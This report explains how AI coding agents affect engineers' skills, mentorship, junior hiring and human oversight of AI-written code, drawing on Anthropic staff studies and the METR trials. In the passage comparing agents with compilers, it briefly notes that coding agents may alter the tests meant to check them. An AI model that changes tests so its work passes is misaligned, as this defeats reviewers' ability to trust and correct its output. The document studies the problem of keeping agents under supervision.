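# How AI coding assistants affect mentorship, engineers' skills and the ability to supervise AI work

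## Why might help with coding weaken the ability to check code?

An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that helps a person write, explain or fix a computer program. At many software companies, these tools now produce much of the code, so engineers spend more of their time supervising the AI, which means directing its work, judging whether the result is right, and correcting it. Engineers have mostly learned to judge code by writing it and by fixing it when it broke. If AI does the writing and fixing, they may get worse at judging code, or the next generation of engineers may never become good at it.

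AI coding tools have changed quickly. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, divides them into three generations. From 2021, products such as GitHub Copilot predicted the rest of a line or function as the engineer typed. From 2023, engineers could discuss a design or an error with chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2025, they have had coding agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as creating files, running tests and trying again when the tests fail. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used agents at work weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Google (2026) said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI generated more than 80% of the code the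 company was adding to its own programs in May 2026.

### Writing, reviewing and teaching

Engineers traditionally start with small, well-defined tasks. At Anthropic, by its own description, a newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says Claude can now work out the method itself when a person supplies the goal, which puts it well beyond newcomers' tasks.

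Before a change to a program goes into use, the engineer who wrote it usually submits it as a "pull request", which shows the old lines beside the new ones. In a process called code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions and either accepts it or sends it back. Code review catches mistakes, and it is also one of the main settings for mentorship, in which more experienced colleagues teach on the job. Junior engineers get comments on their own work and see how other people solve problems. The rest of the teaching is less formal, such as when a junior engineer asks a question across a desk or spends an hour hunting for a bug with a senior colleague.

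Supervising an agent involves more than reading its finished code. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and had each draw a diagram of the process. They divided the work into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating the reusable instructions that agents work from. They adapted these stages from Thomas Sheridan's older scheme for people overseeing autopilots and industrial robots.

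### The paradox of supervision

The paradox of supervision is the argument that supervising AI takes skills which relying on AI may erode. Anthropic (2025) used the phrase in a study of its own engineers. The argument has four premises:

1. Using AI safely takes supervision.
2. Supervision takes skill.
3. Skill takes practice.
4. Using AI reduces practice.

If all four hold, heavy use of AI tends to weaken the ability that makes its use safe, which is engineers' ability to check code. But none of them is true by definition, so each needs evidence.

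Whether people need to supervise AI to use it safely depends on how often it makes mistakes that matter and whether anything else would catch them. Researchers can test this by counting the errors in AI-written code and how many get past automated checks. The answer changes as the models change. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from roughly 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. The remaining sessions, about one in four, went wrong, needed correcting or did not clearly succeed.

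Researchers can test whether supervision takes skill by measuring engineers' skill, giving them all the same faulty program, and seeing whether the better engineers find more of the faults. Deciding which skill to measure is harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which experienced developers controlled agents mainly by giving instructions, approving plans and validating results. If supervision no longer requires reading every line, a decline in the ability to read code line by line matters less.

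To test the link between practice and skill, researchers need to measure how well people perform without AI. For learners, an experimenter can give AI to a random half of a group, then take it away and test everyone. For experts, the useful comparison is between people who kept practising and people who stopped, with both groups also tested at the start.

The claim that AI reduces practice needs testing, though it may seem obvious. Before agents, according to *Agents That Teach* (2026), a developer with a problem searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternatives and wrote a fix that they could justify. An agent removes most of that work. But it may also add other kinds of practice, because the engineer reads more code and works in unfamiliar parts of the system. A proper test would record how many hours people spend using each skill, with and without AI.

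The argument holds only if the practice that AI takes away is the practice that builds the skills supervisors need. Engineers have given up skills before without obvious harm. One engineer pointed out to Anthropic that most programmers lost their deep understanding of how a computer's memory works when newer programming languages began to manage it automatically. Programmers could do without that understanding because the compiler, the software that translates their code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules and rarely needs checking. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* observes that coding agents differ from compilers because they guess at what an unclear instruction meant and may alter the tests that are supposed to check them. The comparison with compilers is therefore reassuring only if agents become about as dependable as compilers.

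In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating chemical plants and aircraft can weaken the skills people need to supervise them. Designers automate whatever they can, she wrote, and leave the human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human has no sound basis for approving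 them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. Her argument applies only partly to software, because a plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act, while a code reviewer can usually take an afternoon. Reviewers more often struggle with the amount of code.

### Three different losses

People who worry about AI and skill often conflate three kinds of loss. In a failure of skill formation, a newcomer never learns to do something because AI always did it. In skill atrophy, an experienced engineer gets worse at something through lack of practice. In the third, an engineer's general ability is intact, but they don't know a particular program because an agent wrote it.

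Unfamiliarity with a program can look like a loss of skill. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but lowered their understanding of the code. When the same people had to extend the program without the agent, most of their early advantage disappeared. This could happen without anyone becoming a worse programmer. Engineers who inherit a colleague's program have the same trouble and overcome it by spending time with the code. Bainbridge noticed something similar in manual operators, who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

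Unfamiliarity does seem to be common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

The three losses also differ in how quickly they can be noticed or repaired. An engineer can get to know a program in hours or days. A rusty skill probably comes back faster than it took to learn. But if a whole cohort of juniors never acquired a skill, the gap may go unnoticed for years, until those juniors have to sign off on other people's work.

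Engineers can also miss errors without having lost any skill. Farrag separates skill decay from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without verifying it, and from complacency, which is growing less alert while monitoring. Even a highly skilled engineer will miss a bug in a change they approve without reading. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations if they only count missed bugs.

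### Four coding skills and one missing word

"Skill" in programming covers several abilities, and AI need not affect them equally. For an experiment on AI and learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, took four from research on how computing courses test their students:

- Debugging is finding an error and working out what causes it.
- Code reading is following what a piece of existing code does.
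- Code writing is producing code, or picking the right way to write it.
- Conceptual understanding is knowing the principles behind a tool, and so how it is meant to work.

Shen and Tamkin argue that debugging, reading code and conceptual understanding matter most for overseeing AI. They consider remembering the exact form of a command less important, because an assistant can supply it, and they left code writing out of their test. This ranking is sensible, but it is their judgement rather than a measured result. It is also unclear whether people can get good at debugging, reading and understanding code without writing much of it.

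A small example shows what the skills are for. Some programs are "asynchronous": while they wait for something slow, such as a reply from a bank, they get on with other work. Suppose an agent proposes this piece of Python for an online shop:

```python
async def cancel_order(order):
    refund_customer(order)
    print("Refund sent")
```

The code reads almost like English, but if `refund_customer` is itself an asynchronous function, the program will print "Refund sent" without moving any money. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only creates a coroutine, a job that starts when the program uses `await`. This program discards the job without starting it. The second line should be `await refund_customer(order)`.

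Python does not treat a forgotten `await` as an error. Trio's *Tutorial*, the introduction to a Python library for asynchronous programs, says that everyone makes this mistake and that Python helps less than they would hope. The program carries on as if it had succeeded, and the only sign of the mistake is a warning that a coroutine "was never awaited". The warning may appear late, because its timing depends on when Python clears unused objects out of memory. Python's *Developing with asyncio*, the official guide to the language's built-in asynchronous tools, describes the same warning and gives the same fix, which is to add the missing `await`.

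To catch the fault by reading, a reviewer needs enough conceptual understanding to know that asynchronous functions need `await`. The reviewer also has to know that `refund_customer` is asynchronous, which these three lines don't show. Its definition is probably in another file, and a reviewer who didn't write that file would have to think to check it. If the change gets through, an engineer will need debugging skill weeks later to connect an angry customer's complaint with an odd line in a log. Automated tests help only if somebody designed them well, because a test that just checks for the message "Refund sent" will pass.

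Software can catch some of these slips. Astral's *trio-sync-call (ASYNC105)* documents a rule that flags calls to Trio's own functions when the `await` is missing. Catching the mistake with `refund_customer` would require a tool that can detect that the shop's own function is asynchronous. Today's agents probably make this mistake rarely, but it is used here because it fits on three lines. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants without AI ran into this error, a coroutine that is never awaited, more often than those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that sorting out such errors is part of how the participants without AI learned the library.

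### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys and interviews are the best source on how work feels and on changes that no instrument records, such as a junior colleague no longer asking questions. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% of the 203 respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the respondents reported both. But people are much worse at judging their own speed and skill. Farrag points to a trial by METR, a research nonprofit, in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster when measurements showed that it had slowed them down. Surveys inside a company have further problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were not anonymous, that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer,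 and that it asked respondents to remember how they had worked a year earlier.

A randomised trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. Engineers who choose to rely on AI may differ from those who do not. Random assignment prevents those differences from determining who uses AI, so the experimenter can attribute a later difference in test scores to the AI. Researchers often express the difference as an effect size, such as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. However, trials are short and artificial. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, covered one Python library and used GPT-4o in a chat window, although they write that skills ideally form over months to years. It is also getting harder to find a comparison group that will go without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, some participants used AI despite being told not to.

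Usage logs record what people did at work on a larger scale than any experiment can. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms. Firms took up AI at different times, so they could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. Coding productivity rose, but with AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Logs don't show how well reviewers understand the code, so more comments could mean worse code, more careful reviewers, or reviewers who no longer know the program. Some logs also don't show the total amount of each kind of work. Anthropic found that new features had grown from 14% to 37% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, but its sampling method could not show whether staff were doing more of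 this work in total.

Employment data can show whether companies are hiring fewer junior engineers, which matters because people who aren't hired miss the practice they would get on the job. The data is weak evidence of why hiring changed, since hiring also depends on interest rates, past over-hiring and the general state of the industry. It also doesn't show what the juniors who are hired are learning.

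## What has Anthropic found by studying its own staff?

Anthropic has collected most of these kinds of evidence about its own workforce. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. It published the results that December. Ten months later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined hiring records, usage logs, staff surveys, calendars and job interviewers' scorecards with 17 interviews. The 2025 study is the better source on mentorship and skill, because its interviewees talked a good deal about both. The 2026 study is better on hiring and on how much work agents now do.

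The models changed a great deal in between. The most capable models in August 2025 were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are far behind today's. The later data run from early 2025 to August 2026, and staff started using new Claude models as they came out, so no single model accounts for the results.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from evidence that Claude makes people productive. It has less reason to publicise engineers' worries about losing their skills, which makes those worries somewhat easier to believe. This reasoning applies less well to the hiring figures, because a report that Claude can do junior engineers' work also advertises Claude.

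### What staff reported in 2025

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures were 28% and 20% a year earlier. About one in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

The year-earlier figures are the least reliable because they rest on memory. Respondents also largely selected themselves. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's Slack channels. The researchers found the other 64 by messaging 207 people across 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. They then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Because the answers weren't anonymous, some people may have described their employer's product too favorably.

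Anthropic had one measurement to compare with these estimates. When its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests (changes that became part of the program) per engineer per day rose by 67%. That roughly fits a reported gain of 50%, though the count doesn't measure the size or usefulness of the changes.

METR's trial gives reason to doubt the estimates, because experienced developers in it wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. Anthropic replies that AI did badly in the trial under particular conditions, such as work on large, complex programs that the developers already knew well, and that its own staff tend not to give Claude that sort of work. This is plausible, but the evidence for it again comes from staff's own reports.

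Most of the reported gain came from doing more work. In almost every category of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time on average and producing considerably more. But some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, generally explaining that they had to debug and clean up its code or work to understand code they had not written. For these engineers, using AI added practice at debugging and reading code, at least with the models of 2025.

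Respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Some work of this kind appears in the transcripts, where 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were "papercut" fixes, small improvements that people usually put off.

### How closely engineers checked Claude's work

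More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. Some may have taken the phrase to mean handing over a task with no checking, while others may have allowed for a light check. Most respondents described working back and forth with Claude and testing its output, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences.

Engineers preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could check easily. They also handed over self-contained pieces of a project, boring jobs and code they planned to throw away. They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on knowing the organisation.

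But some people delegated work because they did not know the area. One said that Claude covered for their inexperience with Linux and with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. A person in that position may be able to see that a fix works but not what else it does. A security engineer said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a talented junior engineer, and that it took experience to recognise the problem.

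People also changed what they were willing to delegate. One engineer compared this change to how they came to use Google Maps. At first they used it only for routes they did not know, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for their daily commute, where they now take whatever route it suggests. They said they used Claude Code in a similar way.

The transcripts show the same trend. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest unbroken run of actions, such as editing a file or running a command, grew from an average of 9.8 actions per transcript to 21.2. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also got harder, rising from an average of 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point difficulty scale. A typical task rated 3.2 was tracking down an error in loading a piece of Python code, and one rated 3.8 was building and tuning a cache, which stores data for quick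 access.

Anthropic interprets the change as Claude needing less oversight. The transcripts show people intervening less, but they can't show whether that was safe. An engineer who sends fewer messages may have a better agent, or may be paying less attention. They may also be reading the finished code carefully after the session ends, which wouldn't appear in the transcript.

### Which practice engineers gave up

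Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, followed by understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%). Shen and Tamkin consider debugging and reading code two of the three most important skills for overseeing AI, so the engineers were getting help with skills they would need to check Claude's work. The security team, whose job includes judging whether code is safe, used Claude Code to understand code in 48.9% of its tasks.

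Engineers who get help with debugging don't necessarily lose the ability to debug, but the interviews suggest how they might. One engineer explained that a person who hunts down a difficult bug reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less about the system. Knowing one program less well is different from losing general debugging skill.

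Another interviewee worried about skill formation because people normally learn a kind of task by solving an easy case before struggling with a harder one, and Claude can let them skip the easy case. A third used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it. In conversations with teammates, this interviewee noticed that they could instantly recall what they had learned by exploring, but had to ask AI about the rest.

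Other engineers were relaxed about the effect on their skills. One said "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could come back if needed. Another said they had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third believed that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. One rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it would make sense only if programming someday went back to how it was before Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

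The relaxed and the worried engineers disagree more about which skills people will need than about what is happening. If engineers never again have to write code unaided, losing that ability does them little harm. One interviewee cared less about being able to do tasks alone than about being able to use AI safely for the tasks that mattered to them. The concern about safe use, the paradox of supervision, remains even if nobody goes back to coding by hand.

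No one tested how well any of these people work without Claude. The engineer who expects their skills to return may be right, and so may the one who thinks they have lost only chart-making, but people who have stopped using a skill can't easily tell how much of it they have lost. Some try to keep their skills, including one engineer who occasionally does a task by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly do it.

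A senior engineer thought the danger was greater for beginners. The engineer used AI mainly when they already knew what a good answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". They said that earlier in their career, they would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving instead of blindly accepting what the model produced.

### Where the questions went

One employee said that they now ask far more questions than before and take 80–90% of them to Claude. If they once took every question to colleagues, they would now have to ask five to ten times as many for their colleagues to hear from them as often. Another said that Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, and that the remaining 20% was crucial. These are two people's estimates, and the study doesn't give a company-wide average.

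Staff mostly took routine questions to Claude and went to colleagues with those that were complex or depended on knowing the organisation. Some were glad not to take up a colleague's time. Others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they went to a person for help. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team had not changed.

The most informative comment on mentorship came from a senior engineer who was sad that junior staff asked them fewer questions, but who also said the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Both could be true, since a junior who asks an AI ten small questions in an afternoon might have saved up two of them for a busy colleague. But the comment is better evidence that juniors ask fewer questions than that they learn faster. Senior engineers can tell directly that people have stopped coming to them. They are less able to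 judge how well juniors are learning, partly because juniors' questions are one of the main ways to find out. A senior colleague can also notice from a routine question that someone has misunderstood something larger, while Claude may answer it without noticing.

Anthropic said at the time that it was looking into how it brings teams together and supports professional development, and that it expected to share more concrete plans in 2026.

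### A smaller share of junior engineers

Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, while the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share barely changed in the company's other departments, where it was about a quarter of both hires and staff, according to Park Junghwan's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the study. A general preference for experienced people would probably have lowered the junior share in those departments too.

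These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, so the number of junior engineers may well have grown. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), an article that quotes the study at length, puts technical staff at 61% of all employees before and 56% after. If Anthropic had 1,000 employees before it tripled, its technical staff would have grown from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from about 128 to 235. This is only a rough guide, because the dates of the published figures don't match exactly. But the junior share of technical hires fell by two-thirds, so Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors as before.

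Anthropic's managers attributed some of the change to AI. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. Talk of needing fewer juniors had begun that January in the teams that used Claude most. They had found they could increasingly leave writing code and finding bugs to Claude, and new models strengthened that view. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior technical hiring a lower priority.

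This is good evidence that AI played a part, though most managers did not say they were hiring less because of it. Managers may also give AI as the reason for a decision that had several causes, particularly at a company that makes AI. A fast-growing company might want experienced people anyway, because they need less training. Promotions could explain some of the fall in the junior share of existing staff, but not the fall in junior hires.

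Wilmers and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to record which abilities interviewers mentioned in thousands of scorecards for people hired since 2024. Over time, hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* describes an interview in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar explanation. He said senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

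In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, calls the fall in junior hiring both unsurprising and depressing. Hochstein notes that Anthropic favours senior people for their judgement, which it doesn't yet trust agents to supply, rather than for their deeper technical knowledge, which hiring managers now emphasise less. Hochstein doubts that the company's interviews are well designed to measure judgement. They may still mostly test coding and system design, with interviewers inferring judgement from how candidates do on those tests.

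The fall in juniors' share of technical staff from 21% to 14% may benefit those who are hired, because the number of more experienced colleagues per junior rose from under four to about six. Whether juniors get more teaching depends on whether those colleagues have time for them and whether the juniors ask.

Calendar data shows that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Some of the increase is due to the company's growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, interprets the rise among technical staff as a sign that they are spending more time on coordination and decisions while agents do the repetitive coding. The data doesn't show whether anyone learned anything in those meetings. The article also reports that work done in unlogged meetings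 and direct messages has become, in the study's words, "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", partly because agents can't see it. This is less encouraging for mentorship, because a junior engineer may prefer to ask a basic question in private.

Anthropic has tried to protect its existing employees by tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of the company's measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. Hiring may be slowing at other employers too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring.

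### More output than anyone can read

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour that its employees worked. The ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one, according to Park Junghwan. To get these figures, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of agents in sessions that an employee had started and was directing. They counted helper agents separately, so three agents running side by side for an hour counted as three hours. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They estimated employees' hours by assuming that each employee worked 40 hours a week.

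The ratio measures how much there is to supervise but is a poor guide to how much gets done, because an agent may do a day's human work in an hour or spend that hour on a failed approach. It also leaves out agents that run entirely by themselves, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, points out, so the full total is higher.

In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer, so the waiting may not be a problem in itself. But it does mean that human attention limits how fast the work can go, which puts pressure on people to answer quickly.

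Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything that their agents produced in a week. They started from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff:

| Staff | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
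|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words per person, and a week has only 168 hours. Much of that output is probably drafts, commands and progress notes that nobody needs to see. But the assumed speed is for ordinary prose, and code takes longer to check. Even if only 5% of the output needed careful reading, it would take an engineer 21 hours, or about half the working week.

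This is a large change from 2025, when engineers described validating most of what Claude gave them. They now have to use their judgement to choose what to read, and the agents don't make this easy. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor sense of what the engineer is doing, which leaves them unable to tell when an interruption is worthwhile.

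Staff have responded by building tools to manage the agents. One set up an agent to sort requests from other agents, and others have one agent review another's work. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and found that its share of conversations with Claude had risen from 10% to 22%. They used an automatic classifier to sort 2,000 chats, based on one-line summaries, into those about doing a task and those about managing agents, such as writing instructions for them or building a dashboard to monitor them. The infrastructure team had the highest share, at 29%. When the April survey asked how AI had changed people's daily work, 20% of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes.

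Meta-work probably makes people better at directing agents. It is less clear whether meta-work maintains the debugging and code-reading skills they need when an agent makes a mistake, especially if another agent does the first round of review.

### Did the agents cause the extra output?

Engineers at Anthropic were making about five times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. The company also grew quickly and the models improved during that time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise came from engineers using agents. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from the first month in which they used agent sessions at least five times.

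They used a method called two-way fixed effects, which in its standard form looks like this:

$$y_{it} = a_i + m_t + bD_{it} + e_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the amount of code that engineer $i$ added in month $t$. $a_i$ allows for some engineers always writing more than others, and $m_t$ allows for some months being busier for everyone. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the engineer has adopted agents and 0 before, and $e_{it}$ is whatever is left over. The researchers want to estimate $b$, the change that comes with adoption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopters went from 1,000 lines a month to 3,000 while non-adopters went from 1,000 to 1,500. The researchers would subtract the non-adopters' 500-line rise from the adopters' 2,000-line rise and attribute the remaining 1,500 lines to adoption.

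Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 survey because the study followed the same people over time and didn't depend on their memories. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might start using agents because they have just begun a big project that needs a lot of new code, and the method would attribute the extra code to the agents. The comparison group is also unusual. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so the 74 who held out may have had jobs that agents didn't suit.

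Wilmers and colleagues also checked the quality of the code. They compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had added to the same part of the program in the same month. They measured how much of it people deleted within 90 days, how much bug fixes removed, and how often people reversed the change outright. They also counted signs of cut corners, such as notes marking unfinished work and comments that switch off automatic warnings. People deleted and reversed the two kinds of code equally often.

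That result is evidence against the fear that agents were filling Anthropic's programs with obviously bad code, but it is weaker evidence about how well people supervise the agents. People delete or reverse code when they notice something wrong with it, so a low rate could mean that the code is good or that nobody is catching its faults. If reviewers had lost some of their skill, the rate would still be low, at least until the faults caused visible trouble. Anthropic could test which explanation is right by planting known errors in agent-written changes and counting how many its reviewers found.

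Outsiders can't repeat the analysis either, because Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying data.

### How unusual Anthropic's staff are

Anthropic's employees expect far more from AI than other people do. They have early access to new models, work in a company that has reorganised itself around AI, and in many cases own its stock. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of Anthropic staff and US adults to mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, dates it to August 2026 and lists 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults as respondents. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but staff expected that by 2030 it would be able to do 75% of their own work, measured by time, while employed US adults expected 28%. More than half of the staff expected it to be able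 to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

Anthropic staff also reported larger current gains. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Better tools and more practice could explain the gap, but so could enthusiasm.

These expectations may affect skills directly. An engineer who thinks AI will do most of the job by 2030 has little reason to spend an afternoon debugging by hand, and a manager who agrees has little reason to spend years training a beginner. At a company where people are less sure, the same tools might lead to more deliberate practice and more junior hiring. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their findings probably did not generalise to other organisations at the time, although they, like Wilmers and colleagues, think the company may be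 an early sign of what will happen elsewhere.

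## How large are the productivity gains, and how much of the work is new?

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them 50% more productive. But in a randomised trial earlier that year, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, measured by the hours they logged on each task. How far each figure can be trusted matters because companies hope to gain productivity in return for any harm to teaching and skill.

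### A trial that found a slowdown

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had spent five years on their projects, which contained about 1.1 million lines of code each.

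The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

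Becker and colleagues measured the effect as the percentage change in time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative value means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, the estimate was +19%, meaning tasks took longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. The researchers adjusted for that.

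Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to estimate because a developer does each task only once and has to imagine doing it the other way. The screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. Some also found the work less tiring, which may have made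 it seem to take less time.

Becker and colleagues found some evidence about why AI slowed developers down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI also did worst on the tasks that developers knew best, where they had years of unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The researchers called these explanations speculative and warned against applying the 19% slowdown to small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also thought more reliable models might speed up even these developers.

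### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to test whether newer tools had changed the result. Its 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect, but the first trial had found a clear slowdown only months before.

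METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. More of them refused to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

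Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%, even if they do everything else correctly.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the rules. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its data was only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become.

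*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%, with a range of 5–25% depending on the developer and the task. It also gives an estimate of about 20% based on assumptions chosen to favour AI. This higher estimate may be closer to what keen users experienced in late 2025, but it can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

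The developers' reluctance is not evidence that they had lost their skills, since people can dislike doing something they are still able to do. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But developers who avoid working by hand even when paid to do so are getting less practice, and this reduced practice is one of the premises of the paradox of supervision.

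### Counting output instead of hours

Many studies count what developers produce instead of timing their work. The best-known field experiments are by Cui and colleagues, who gave a random selection of developers at large companies access to an early, autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that developers with access completed 26% more tasks per week. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because today's agents do a different job from autocomplete.

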